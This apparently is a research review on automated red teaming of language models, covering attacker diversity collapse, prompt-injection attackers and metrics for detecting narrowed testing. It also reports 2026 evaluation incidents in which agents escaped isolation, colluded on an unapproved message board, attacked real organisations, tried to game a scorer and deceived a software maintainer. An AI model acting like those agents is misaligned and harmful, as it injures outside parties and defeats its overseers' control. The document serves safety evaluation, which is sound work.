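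A rough calculation from their figures also suggests that if an attacker went from using a different strategy in every attempt to using the same one every time, the average distance between its attacks would fall to between 71% and 81% of its starting value. So a complete collapse of strategy might not take ADR below 0.75. Values near 0.6 suggest that something besides strategy has converged, such as the details of the pretext. Tava used a different encoder, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but one of the three runs fits this interpretation. In that run, the mix of strategy families became more even during training, while the average distance between attacks from the same family fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

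### Attacking a fixed target or one that learns

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the training, with one run of each. In the first, the target learned alongside the attacker, as before. In the second, the target never changed. The third was like the first, but with the attacker's learning rate halved. The success rates in the table are the share of all attacks that worked against the original target.

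| | Co-trained target | Fixed target | Co-trained target, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attack success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed much sooner against a fixed target than against a co-trained one, but by the end the two runs differed little. Training the target seems to have delayed the collapse by about six updates without preventing it. Halving the learning rate left the attacker with more variety but less success. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the half-rate attacker had an average ADR of 0.75, against 0.93 with the ordinary co-trained target and 0.68 with the fixed one. Each average comes from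 only one to four checkpoints, but together they suggest that the half-rate attacker was still varied after 12 updates largely because it had learned so little.

The comparison used one run of each version, so chance could account for part of the early gap. The first two versions had identical settings until the first target update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 after two attacker updates. The co-trained run also seems to have been unusually varied. The three earlier co-trained runs had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates, so the average for all four is about 0.76. The typical advantage of a co-trained target at that point may therefore be nearer 0.27 than the 0.40 in the table. Tava planned in advance to compare the versions after 12 updates, but extended the runs to 24 after seeing those results, so the later convergence is an exploratory finding.

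Other researchers are more optimistic about targets that learn. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model as both attacker and target. An attacker trained against a fixed target converged on a few types of attack, while the self-play model's attacks were 17.8% more diverse. That figure compares two trained attackers, so on its own it doesn't show that self-play preserved the variety of attacks the model started with. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025), which trained attackers and targets together in systems of several cooperating agents, reports that the diversity of attacks rose and fell but ended higher than it began. OpenAI trains GPT-Red against a varied population of learning targets so that the attacker doesn't adapt to the quirks of one.

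These results may conflict with Tava's less than they seem to. A target that learns to resist the pattern the attacker relies on should keep the attacker varied, because that pattern stops earning rewards. Tava's target apparently didn't learn to do this, since 57% to 65% of the attacks still worked against the latest version of the co-trained target over the last four updates. Each target update was also only about 12 optimisation steps. A target that learned faster might have forced the attacker to keep changing, and Tava says that training the target more extensively could give different results.

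### Six possible causes

The second study tested six explanations, each of which would leave different traces in the records.

| Possible cause | How it would narrow the attacks | What Tava found |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation by the target | The target learns to refuse some attacks, so fewer kinds still work | The attacks narrowed sooner when the target never changed |
| Success edge | Some patterns work better than others for reasons unrelated to training | Present in every version, but its source is unknown |
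| Reward reinforcement | Each update makes successful patterns more common, so they produce still more successes | Fits the records, but not directly tested |
| Cap on training data | Each update uses at most 512 attacks, and the selection might over-represent some patterns | The selected attacks were as varied as the rest |
| Large updates | A few violent changes push the attacker into a narrow region | The attacks narrowed even when every update was small |
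| Measurement | ADR falls because the attacks get longer, or because of how the encoder works | Length explains part of the fall |

The cap on training data is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the selection was random and the selected attacks had 98% to 101% of the spread of all valid attacks. Large updates are harder to rule out completely. The fixed-target run had the largest early updates and narrowed first, so those updates may have made it narrow sooner. But large updates can't be the main cause, because the half-rate run had no large updates and still lost about 30% of its spread.

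The target can't need to adapt for attacks to narrow either, since they narrowed when it didn't. The two remaining explanations could work together. Differences in success rate would determine which pattern wins, and reinforcement through rewards would turn a modest lead into dominance.

### Attacks that resemble earlier successes

Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same behaviour in the previous round. The new attack was more likely to succeed if the earlier one had. This success edge was 13 to 14 percentage points over the first 12 updates in all three versions, and 10 to 14 points after that. It was about the same whether or not the target had just been updated, so the target's training had done little to make previously successful approaches less effective.

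Tava also tracked the most common four-word opening in each round. With the co-trained target, 7% to 16% of attacks shared the leading opening between updates 7 and 11, and 83% to 88% did in the last four updates. Attacks that used the leading opening were only slightly more successful, working 62% of the time over the last six updates, compared with 52% for the others. The attacker had therefore almost abandoned alternatives that worked about half the time, as in the example in which four attempts lost ground although two of them succeeded. A developer would want to know about weaknesses that attackers can exploit half the time, even if another attack works slightly more often.

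The attacker also came to use its most common opening for more behaviours, and its attacks for different harms became more alike, so it was taking much the same approach whatever it was asked to do.

Tava doesn't establish why some attack patterns succeeded more often than others. The target may be weaker against those patterns. But a single automated classifier judged every attack, and nobody audited its decisions. If the classifier tends to mark certain kinds of harmless answer as harmful, the attacker would learn to elicit those answers, and part of the rise in its success rate would come from misclassification. A second judge, a human audit, and tests of the same attacks on another target would help to separate these possibilities. Training may also have made the attacker better at carrying out the pattern it used most, so the narrowing itself may partly explain that pattern's higher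 success rate.

### The case for blaming the reward

The leading explanation for the narrowing is that the reward depends only on whether an attack succeeds. In Tava's three earlier runs, the successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks after every one of the 72 updates, including the first. If the algorithm favours the successful attacks, each round should start with an attacker that produces slightly less varied attacks. Scores in the co-trained run also fit this explanation, as attacks with the leading opening had positive average scores while that opening was becoming dominant, and the alternatives later had negative ones.

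This evidence is good but circumstantial, because Tava didn't measure whether an update made a given successful attack more probable. An indirect check gave mixed results. If reinforcement drives the process, a strategy family that is over-represented among one round's successes should grow in the next round. The correlation between over-representation and growth was weak or close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and stronger in the three new ones (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). The most direct test would be to change the reward, which Tava didn't do. The finding about successful attacks is also ambiguous, because if some strategies succeed more often than others, successful attacks would be less varied even if reinforcement had no effect.

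GRPO gives heavy weight to lone successes, which could also have reduced variety. In the earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied between 45% and 66% of the positive scores over the first three updates, but less than 8% over the last three. Variety kept falling after their share had shrunk, so lone successes can't explain the later decline, though they may have influenced which pattern took over.

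Evidence from outside red-teaming shows that reinforcement can cause collapse even when no option succeeds more often than the others. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO to train a very simple model with three equally correct answers. The model settled on one of them, even when it started with no preference. By chance, one answer came up more often in the early samples and received more reinforcement, until the others became too rare to recover. The answers did not vary in length or quality and the judge had no bias, so the complications in Tava's experiments don't apply here. But this model was far simpler than an attacker writing paragraphs, so the result doesn't show how much of Tava's decline the same mechanism explains.

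Other trained attackers have narrowed in a similar way. *PIPETTE* (2026) examined attackers that hide instructions in material an agent reads. Some received an extra reward for diversity, but they could earn it by rewording a few strategies, and their coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving during training. According to the paper, rewarding a repeated strategy as much as a new one "likely contributes" to this. Song and colleagues also warn that attackers can converge on a narrow set of prompts when success is the only reward.

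However, the problem may be broader than "success-only reward" suggests. AdvGRPO's attackers also collapsed, even though its reward was graded and had several parts, including scores for the attack's coherence and its faithfulness to the objective. Like Tava's reward, AdvGRPO's gave nothing for trying a different approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly conclude that the group-relative method rewards whichever framing works reliably and does not encourage alternatives.

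To test this, a researcher could train several attackers that differ only in whether they earn a reward for novelty, and compare their variety at the same success rate. If the attackers with the reward stayed varied, it would be much harder to attribute the narrowing to the target, the judge or the length of the attacks. The researcher would need several runs with and without the reward, because identical set-ups differed so much after two updates. A second encoder would also be needed, because Tava's results all depend on one. The 26 behaviours are a small sample too, and Tava set aside a much larger test set but did not score it.

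### Narrower methods, the same harms

In Tava's and Bullwinkel's experiments, the researchers chose the harms. The attacker had to attack each behaviour it was given from a list, however hard, so it could narrow its methods but had to keep every harm. The results are evidence of narrowing within a scenario. They can't show whether automated testing leads a programme to choose too few scenarios, and the listed behaviours also don't specify an actor. Tava's second study left out chemical and biological behaviours, the subject of much of the dispute over scenario choice. Both of Tava's studies used single messages between two fairly small open models, so it is uncertain how far the figures apply to long conversations or to an attacker as large as GPT-Red.

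Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice of harm could narrow as well. Their attacker had more freedom. It rewrote supplied requests and could change their subject, because the reward checked only that harmful requests stayed harmful and harmless ones stayed harmless. When the researchers trained the attacker against a fixed target, requests on many subjects converged on a few themes, including disinformation and social media campaigns. When they used self-play, the subjects still ranged from nuclear weapons to offensive stereotypes.

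We would expect this from the arithmetic of GRPO. If the 16 attempts in a group can pursue different harms, attempts at the harm the target resists least will succeed more often than average, and the attacker will drift towards that harm. The safeguards against the most severe harms are often the strongest, so an attacker that was free to choose might stop testing those harms before others. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, for example by giving an attacker a list of actors and harms and recording which ones it still chose after 24 updates.

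## What recorded misuse and the 2026 incidents show about missed scenarios

A developer can also check its choice of scenarios against harms that have happened. Developers publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published accounts of models that attacked outside organisations during tests.

### What threat reports leave out

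The misuse cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in 2025 included extortion, scams, fraudulent job applications, covert political influence and espionage. Some of the people behind them worked in organised groups or for states, unlike the lone novice with a virus who appears in many weapons tests. Dividing up testing in proportion to the published cases would still be a mistake, because they are not a random sample. A case gets into a report only if it happened on the company's own service and the company noticed it and decided to publish it.

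Suppose 10,000 people use a model for fraud and ten use it for weapons research. The developer notices 1% of the fraudsters and publishes a tenth of those cases. It notices half of the weapons researchers but publishes nothing about them, because the details could help others do the same. Readers would see ten fraud cases and no weapons cases, just as they would if nobody had used the model for weapons research.

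The share of misuse that gets detected is unknown and probably varies widely by type of misuse. Someone who sends thousands of scam messages is easier to spot than someone who asks three careful questions, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no trace on the developer's servers. Monitoring teams also look hardest for the harms that already worry them. If a company's recorded misuse cases match its list of tests, that may only mean the same priorities produced both.

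A well-documented case proves that a scenario is realistic, which is a good reason to add it to a programme that lacks it. But the developer can't tell from the case how many tests the scenario deserves. Threat reports cover people who misuse models, so they are a poor source for failures in which the model itself is the actor, as it was in the 2026 incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It left out the safeguards of its released products to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet, which the company had intended to prevent, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

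Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and, according to OpenAI's technical account, downloaded four private code repositories.

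Impossible tasks contributed a lot to the incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't actually check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

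The difference between these two explanations matters when writing a scenario from the incident. A tester who leaves an answer key where agents can find it would learn whether they steal answers, but could miss agents that already have the answer and attack a third party anyway.

Earlier published tests covered parts of this failure. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which it called the first systematic benchmark of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which a test runs. It doesn't measure whether an agent would break out unasked because its task looked impossible. No published test seems to have combined the main elements of the July attack, which were unsolvable tasks, agents that cooperated across separate runs, and a real organisation outside the exercise.

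But OpenAI's staff had seen some of those elements. In late May an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That seems fair, but readers of the timeline now know which alert mattered. Judging the 27 June decision would also require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out not to matter.

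### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports a review of 141,006 runs. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, which measure hacking ability by having a model break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, Claude did have access, and in six runs it broke into the systems of real organisations.

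| Model | What occurred | Once there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of company data | It continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | It reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
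| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently at that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts would have a 96% chance of finding none. But four of the six came from the same fictional scenario, so they weren't independent. The failure was very rare across all the evaluations but may have been fairly common in that scenario, so an average over many scenarios can hide a serious problem in one of them.

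These exercises measured how well Claude could attack a target and were not designed to test whether it would notice that the target was real. Anthropic's published tests seem to have had the same gap, since its July system card lacked the section on out-of-scope cyberattacks that September's included. Anthropic had worried about the general problem before then. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company had acknowledged that an earlier model's most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. It had also found that long sessions on a network were hard to test in a short time.

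Irregular also worked for OpenAI. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, also given internet access by mistake, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. Two developers with different frameworks can therefore miss the same scenario if they buy their tests from the same supplier.

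In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It has since corrected that diagnosis, according to the headline of noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. In August a fourth incident surfaced that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. After a first filter, Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, and Anthropic reports no further case of similar or worse severity. The filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it was suited to finding more incidents of the same type. It could have missed an agent that did something harmful without going online.

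### From an incident to a new test

AISI had an incident of its own in the same week as Anthropic's disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

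Anthropic had suggested that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. AISI's experience gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two actions, said AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. But AISI did not specifically forbid agents to use the internet for attacks or to deceive people.

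By September AISI had turned this kind of failure into a repeatable test. It put models in a simulation that included internet targets outside the task's scope, and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally.

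The new test let AISI compare rates between models without putting a real maintainer at risk. Its result contrasts with OpenAI's broader assessment. OpenAI's system card for Astra says that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings could be right, because ordinary coding work may seldom give a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's exercise gave it a hacking task. Completing an attack also takes skill as well as willingness, so differences in ability may partly explain both Astra's higher rate and GPT-5.5's clean record. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation.

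OpenAI also made a new test from its incident. It measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and OpenAI found that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. That result is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about research models, which were running without those protections in July.

The first tests of a failure like this are very useful because hardly any existed before, but they become less useful once models learn to pass them, as happened with Anthropic's blackmail test. A programme that kept adding variations on the July attacks would then be fixating on them, even though it had started from real events. AISI seems aware of this danger. It says information from earlier incidents is valuable, but calls finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

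A later exercise shows how a fix can be too narrow. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its newest simulated network with the internet off. But another configuration error gave the models more access inside the network than the researchers had intended. The error affected what the test measured and put nobody outside it at risk. Turning off the internet had dealt with the cause of the last incident, but not with the wider problem of environments that differ from what their designers believe.

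The incidents are also a selective sample, like the cases in threat reports. They all came from cyber evaluations, where testers gave capable agents offensive tasks, removed the usual safeguards and kept detailed transcripts. After OpenAI disclosed its case, other organisations searched the same kind of transcript. Agents that do accounts or run laboratory equipment may fail in different ways that nobody has yet looked for, so these incidents are weak evidence that cyberattacks are the main way agents fail.

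### Never considered, ranked low or tested badly

Testers can miss a scenario because they never thought of it, gave it low priority, or tested it badly. The three organisations' accounts contain some evidence for each explanation.

| | Never considered | Considered and ranked low | Tested badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It calls the coordination between agents unexpected | Staff let a run continue after the June alert | Some tasks may have had no solution |
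| Anthropic | Neither it nor Irregular knew that the agents had internet access | It says that a purely fictional exercise may appear low-risk | The prompt was wrong about internet access, and nobody had checked |
| AISI | It did not expect agents to act against real people | It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models | Some prompts were faulty, and no one monitored the runs live |

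Faults in a test are the easiest to establish, because the prompts, settings and logs survive. All three organisations have admitted such faults, but they designed these exercises to measure hacking ability. They apparently weren't testing whether a model would attack outsiders unasked, which leaves mainly the first two explanations for the failure that occurred.

AISI's account comes closest to settling whether the risk had been considered beforehand. The institute says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had therefore considered the risk and ranked it low, although it had not foreseen how serious the agents' actions would be. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI had imagined a message board before May, but by the end of June some responders knew of one and thought the run could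 continue, while the leaders above them had not grasped its significance. Anthropic had a general worry about long sessions on a network, but its account doesn't establish whether anyone applied that worry to a capture-the-flag exercise.

Documents written before the incidents are better evidence of what testers expected than later recollections. The programmer Willison called AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters, but he wrote this after he knew the outcome. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The two comments don't contradict each other, because they are about different events, and neither shows what a careful tester would have predicted in the spring.

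Further investigation may not settle the matter either, unless its scope changes. Wijk and colleagues' remit did not include OpenAI's handling of the warnings. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's list of questions from that proposal includes whether agents deceived people, whether they colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Those questions are about the models. To find out why the evaluators had expected something else, an investigator would need the list of risks they drew up before the test, including those they decided not to pursue.

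## How to detect that testing has narrowed

The list of risks that an investigator would want after an incident is also useful while testing is still going on. If a team records which scenario each test belongs to, it can notice its tests crowding into a few cells and ask why. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the first round, list the actors, harms and attack methods that tests might involve, and define each one.
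2. Log the actor, harm, method and round of every test, including tests that fail.
3. After each round, count the tests for each pairing of actor and harm. Within each scenario, separately count how often testers tried each method on each target behaviour.
4. Compare the counts with those of earlier rounds, under the same definitions.
5. For each crowded cell, compare the number of tests with the estimated risk, and check whether the latest tests found anything new.

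The log has to describe what each test did, which may differ from the assigned goal. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained an attacker to pursue any goal that a user describes in plain language. On some goals outside its training, none of its attacks succeeded, because the language model that prepared its instructions had altered the goals so much that the attacks no longer aimed at what the detector was checking for. A log of assigned goals would have counted those harms as tested when they had not been.

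Testers also need to log results by type of harm. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained against a general content filter might learn only to elicit profanity, even though the filter can detect many other harms. The attacker's overall success rate could be high, and only a breakdown by harm would reveal the problem.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the number of cells a team has reached, but it can hide how unevenly the team's successes are spread across them. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage by how many of six threat categories an attacker activates, so one success in a category counts as much as a thousand.

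Shannon entropy takes account of how the tests are distributed. If *pᵢ* is the share of tests in cell *i*, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Empty cells add nothing to the sum. Entropy is highest when every cell has the same number of tests and falls to zero when one cell has them all. Its units are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it to exp(H), the effective number of cells, which is the number of equally used cells that would have the same entropy.

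The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares, Σ pᵢ². It equals the probability that two tests picked at random, with replacement, come from the same cell, so a higher value means more concentration.

The table applies these measures to an invented programme with ten cells and 100 tests in each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in the most-used cell | 10 | 46 | 82 | 138 |
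| Tests in each of the other nine | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Entropy, H | 2.30 | 1.88 | 0.87 | 1.88 |
| Effective number of cells, exp(H) | 10 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

In round 3, the crowded cell contributes 0.82 × 0.198, or 0.163, to the entropy. The other nine contribute 0.02 × 3.912 each, or 0.704 together. The total is 0.867, so the effective number of cells is exp(0.867), or about 2.4. The team still reached all ten cells, so a simple count would show no change since round 1. Combining the rounds is also misleading, because it gives an effective number of 6.5 when the latest round's is 2.4.

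Entropy gives small cells more weight than the concentration index does. In round 3, the nine minor cells account for about four-fifths of the entropy but only 0.5% of the index. The index is therefore better for checking whether one cell dominates, while entropy is more sensitive to whether a team is still testing its minor scenarios.

Small differences between rounds may be due to chance. If a team assigned 100 tests to ten cells at random, the effective number would average about 9.6 rather than 10, and with 20 tests, about 8. A short round therefore tends to look more concentrated than a long one, so a fair comparison uses the same number of tests from each.

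Changing the definitions can have a much larger effect. Suppose that after round 3 the team splits its crowded cell into five narrower ones and finds that the 82 tests divide equally among them. The effective number rises from 2.4 to 8.9, although nobody has run a new test. A team that revises its categories should also recalculate the earlier rounds.

The result also depends on which column of the log the team counts. Gupta and colleagues published a summary of the adversary, goal and resources in each of their four weapons scenarios, so an outsider can do the calculation. Counting each scenario once, the effective number of weapon types is 4, so an analysis by weapon type alone would find no concentration. The effective number of actor types is only about 1.8, because three of the actors are lone attackers and one is a smuggler.

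### When a crowded cell is a problem

An effective number of 2.4 may be reasonable. The formulas treat all cells alike, so they give the same result whether the 82 tests concern an engineered virus or rude jokes. An evaluator has to compare the programme's tests with the risks before calling it fixated.

One rough check is to divide a cell's share of the tests by its share of the estimated risk. If the crowded cell accounts for 80% of the risk, its 82% of the tests is about proportionate, but if it accounts for only 10%, it gets about eight times its share. Risk estimates are often too uncertain for small mismatches to be meaningful. For example, the top of Righetti's range for a single scenario was about 250 times the bottom. Repeating the calculation with the highest plausible estimate for the crowded cell and the lowest for the others helps account for this uncertainty. If the cell still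 has far more than its share of the tests, the case for fixation is strong.

Because rare failures take more tests to find, the number of tests shouldn't simply be proportional to the risk, even if the risk estimates are perfect. The team also needs to know whether its latest tests in the crowded cell are still finding anything new. If the first 100 tests revealed twelve kinds of failure and the last 100 revealed no new ones, another 100 of the same sort probably won't help, though a different sort of test might.

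This check doesn't work in a cell where no test has found a failure, because there is nothing to classify. The team instead has to work out how likely its tests would be to find no failures at the failure rate it is worried about.

### Categories, wording and meaning

Whether a finding counts as new depends on how researchers compare it with earlier findings. They use three main kinds of measure, and each can miss a change that another would detect.

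| Measure | What it compares | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Labels such as "role-play" or "coded text" | Attacks with the same label becoming nearly identical |
| Wording | Words or word sequences that attacks share | The same strategy in different words |
| Embeddings | Numerical representations of each text's meaning | A change of strategy when the topic stays the same |

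One of Tava's training runs shows how categories can mislead. Attacks of the same family moved closer together in embedding distance, while the concentration index for families of attack strategy fell from 0.400 to 0.277. The inverse of that index, which is another way to calculate the effective number of families, rose from 2.5 to 3.6. A team that looked only at the categories would have concluded that the attacks were becoming more varied.

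Either measure could be wrong, since the automatic family labels are broad and the distances all come from one encoder. The two results are still compatible, because one measures how often the attacker used each family and the other measures how much its attacks varied within each family.

In the later experiments, Tava also compared the wording of pairs of attacks, measuring the proportion of their three-word sequences that appeared in only one of the two. The average was 0.95 after the first round and barely changed. That is close to the maximum of 1, and two attacks with 100 sequences each would score about 0.95 even if they shared nine or ten. The narrowing was visible in how the attacks began. In the run with a fixed target, the most common four-word opening appeared in 26% of attacks in the first round, 66% in the twelfth, and at least 80% in each of the last four.

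Embedding-based measures of variety are also hard to compare between studies. Padmakumar and colleagues measured the average similarity of successful attacks on each goal. An untrained attacker's successes were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers, but among trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. The second result seems to conflict with Tava's finding that variety falls as success rises, but Tava measured all valid attacks, including failures, and followed the same attacker over time. Padmakumar and colleagues also gave their attacker many examples and disguises to work from, so part of the variety may have come from its instructions.

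### Many rewordings of a few strategies

A measure of attack diversity becomes less trustworthy once an attacker is rewarded for improving it. *PIPETTE* examines two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding attacks for differing in wording or embedding distance. The attacker learned to earn this reward by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text at the beginning, while its underlying strategy stayed the same. PISmith's training instead encouraged unpredictable word choice, but did so less once attacks were succeeding.

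To track strategies rather than wording, *PIPETTE* used a language model to explain how each successful attack redirected the agent. It grouped the explanations into a "dictionary" of recurring strategies, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and rebuilt it after every 25 training steps from all the successes so far. Each time, a language model graded how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks that neither attacker had produced. This score should rise if an attacker keeps discovering strategies that also appear in other attacks.

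On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against one target model and 0.35 against another. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first two stages, although it was still finding successful attacks. The researchers suggest that the score fell because repeated strategies had come to dominate the dictionary. Strategies can't have disappeared, because each dictionary drew on all earlier successes. The score also depends on the separate attacks the researchers chose, so an attacker could discover a useful strategy and get no credit because those attacks don't use it.

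The diagnosis would matter most if repetitive attacks made poor training material, and there is some evidence that they do. Against one target, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train that target to resist the attacks, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection was weaker. The most effective of three unfamiliar attacks beat it on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the version trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection also gave a worse result in two of three other comparisons, but those three differences amount to only one or two tasks each. Most of the support therefore comes from a single comparison, and each test used only 40 tasks.

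A red team would do well to judge variety by a measure that the attacker has no incentive to satisfy, and to read a sample of the attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed their attacker's reliance on fiction by reading what it wrote. Human labels are fallible too. *STADS*, a paper on software testing discussed below, cites a study in which taxonomic experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee. It would be wise to have two people label the same attacks independently and check how often they agree.

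### Estimating what a search has missed

Even good labels describe only what testers have found. To estimate how much remains, statisticians use a method that, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014), Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park in the 1940s and Good published in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to a type nobody has seen yet:

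Û = f₁ / n

Here *n* is the number of findings and *f₁* is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 25 of 100 successful attacks are of types that occur only once, the estimated probability that the next success will be of a new type is 25%.

Setting aside each finding in turn shows why. The finding would have been new if its type doesn't appear among the others, which happens only when that type occurs once. The share of such findings is *f₁/n*, which estimates the chance that the next finding will be of a new type.

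*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with observing that software testing, like ecology, is about discovering species. *STADS* (2018) develops the idea for fuzzing, in which a program runs software on millions of altered inputs to make it crash. A "species" here is a path, roughly a distinct route through the software's code.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
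| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The fuzzer found almost 5,000 new paths in the first 12 hours and only about 150 in the next 12. The Good-Turing estimate correctly indicated that the search was closer to finished after 24 hours than after 12, whereas the time since the last discovery suggested the opposite. A red team that decides whether to continue based on how recently it found something new can make the same mistake.

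The estimate is the probability that the next attempt will find a new type. It doesn't measure how many types remain or how bad they are. Even if the probability is one in a million, many rare types could remain, including one that could kill thousands of people.

### Why a narrow search can look finished

Good-Turing estimation assumes that the same search will continue. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), which applies it to solution strategies for mathematical problems, states the usual condition that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. *STADS* allows a fuzzer to generate some inputs more often than others, as long as this pattern doesn't change much, but then the result applies only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate.

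A hypothetical red team settles into a habit. In each of two rounds, it makes 100 successful attacks on the same model in the same scenario.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | 40 | 3 |
| Types seen exactly once | 25 | 0 |
| Estimated chance that the next success is of a new type | 25% | 0% |

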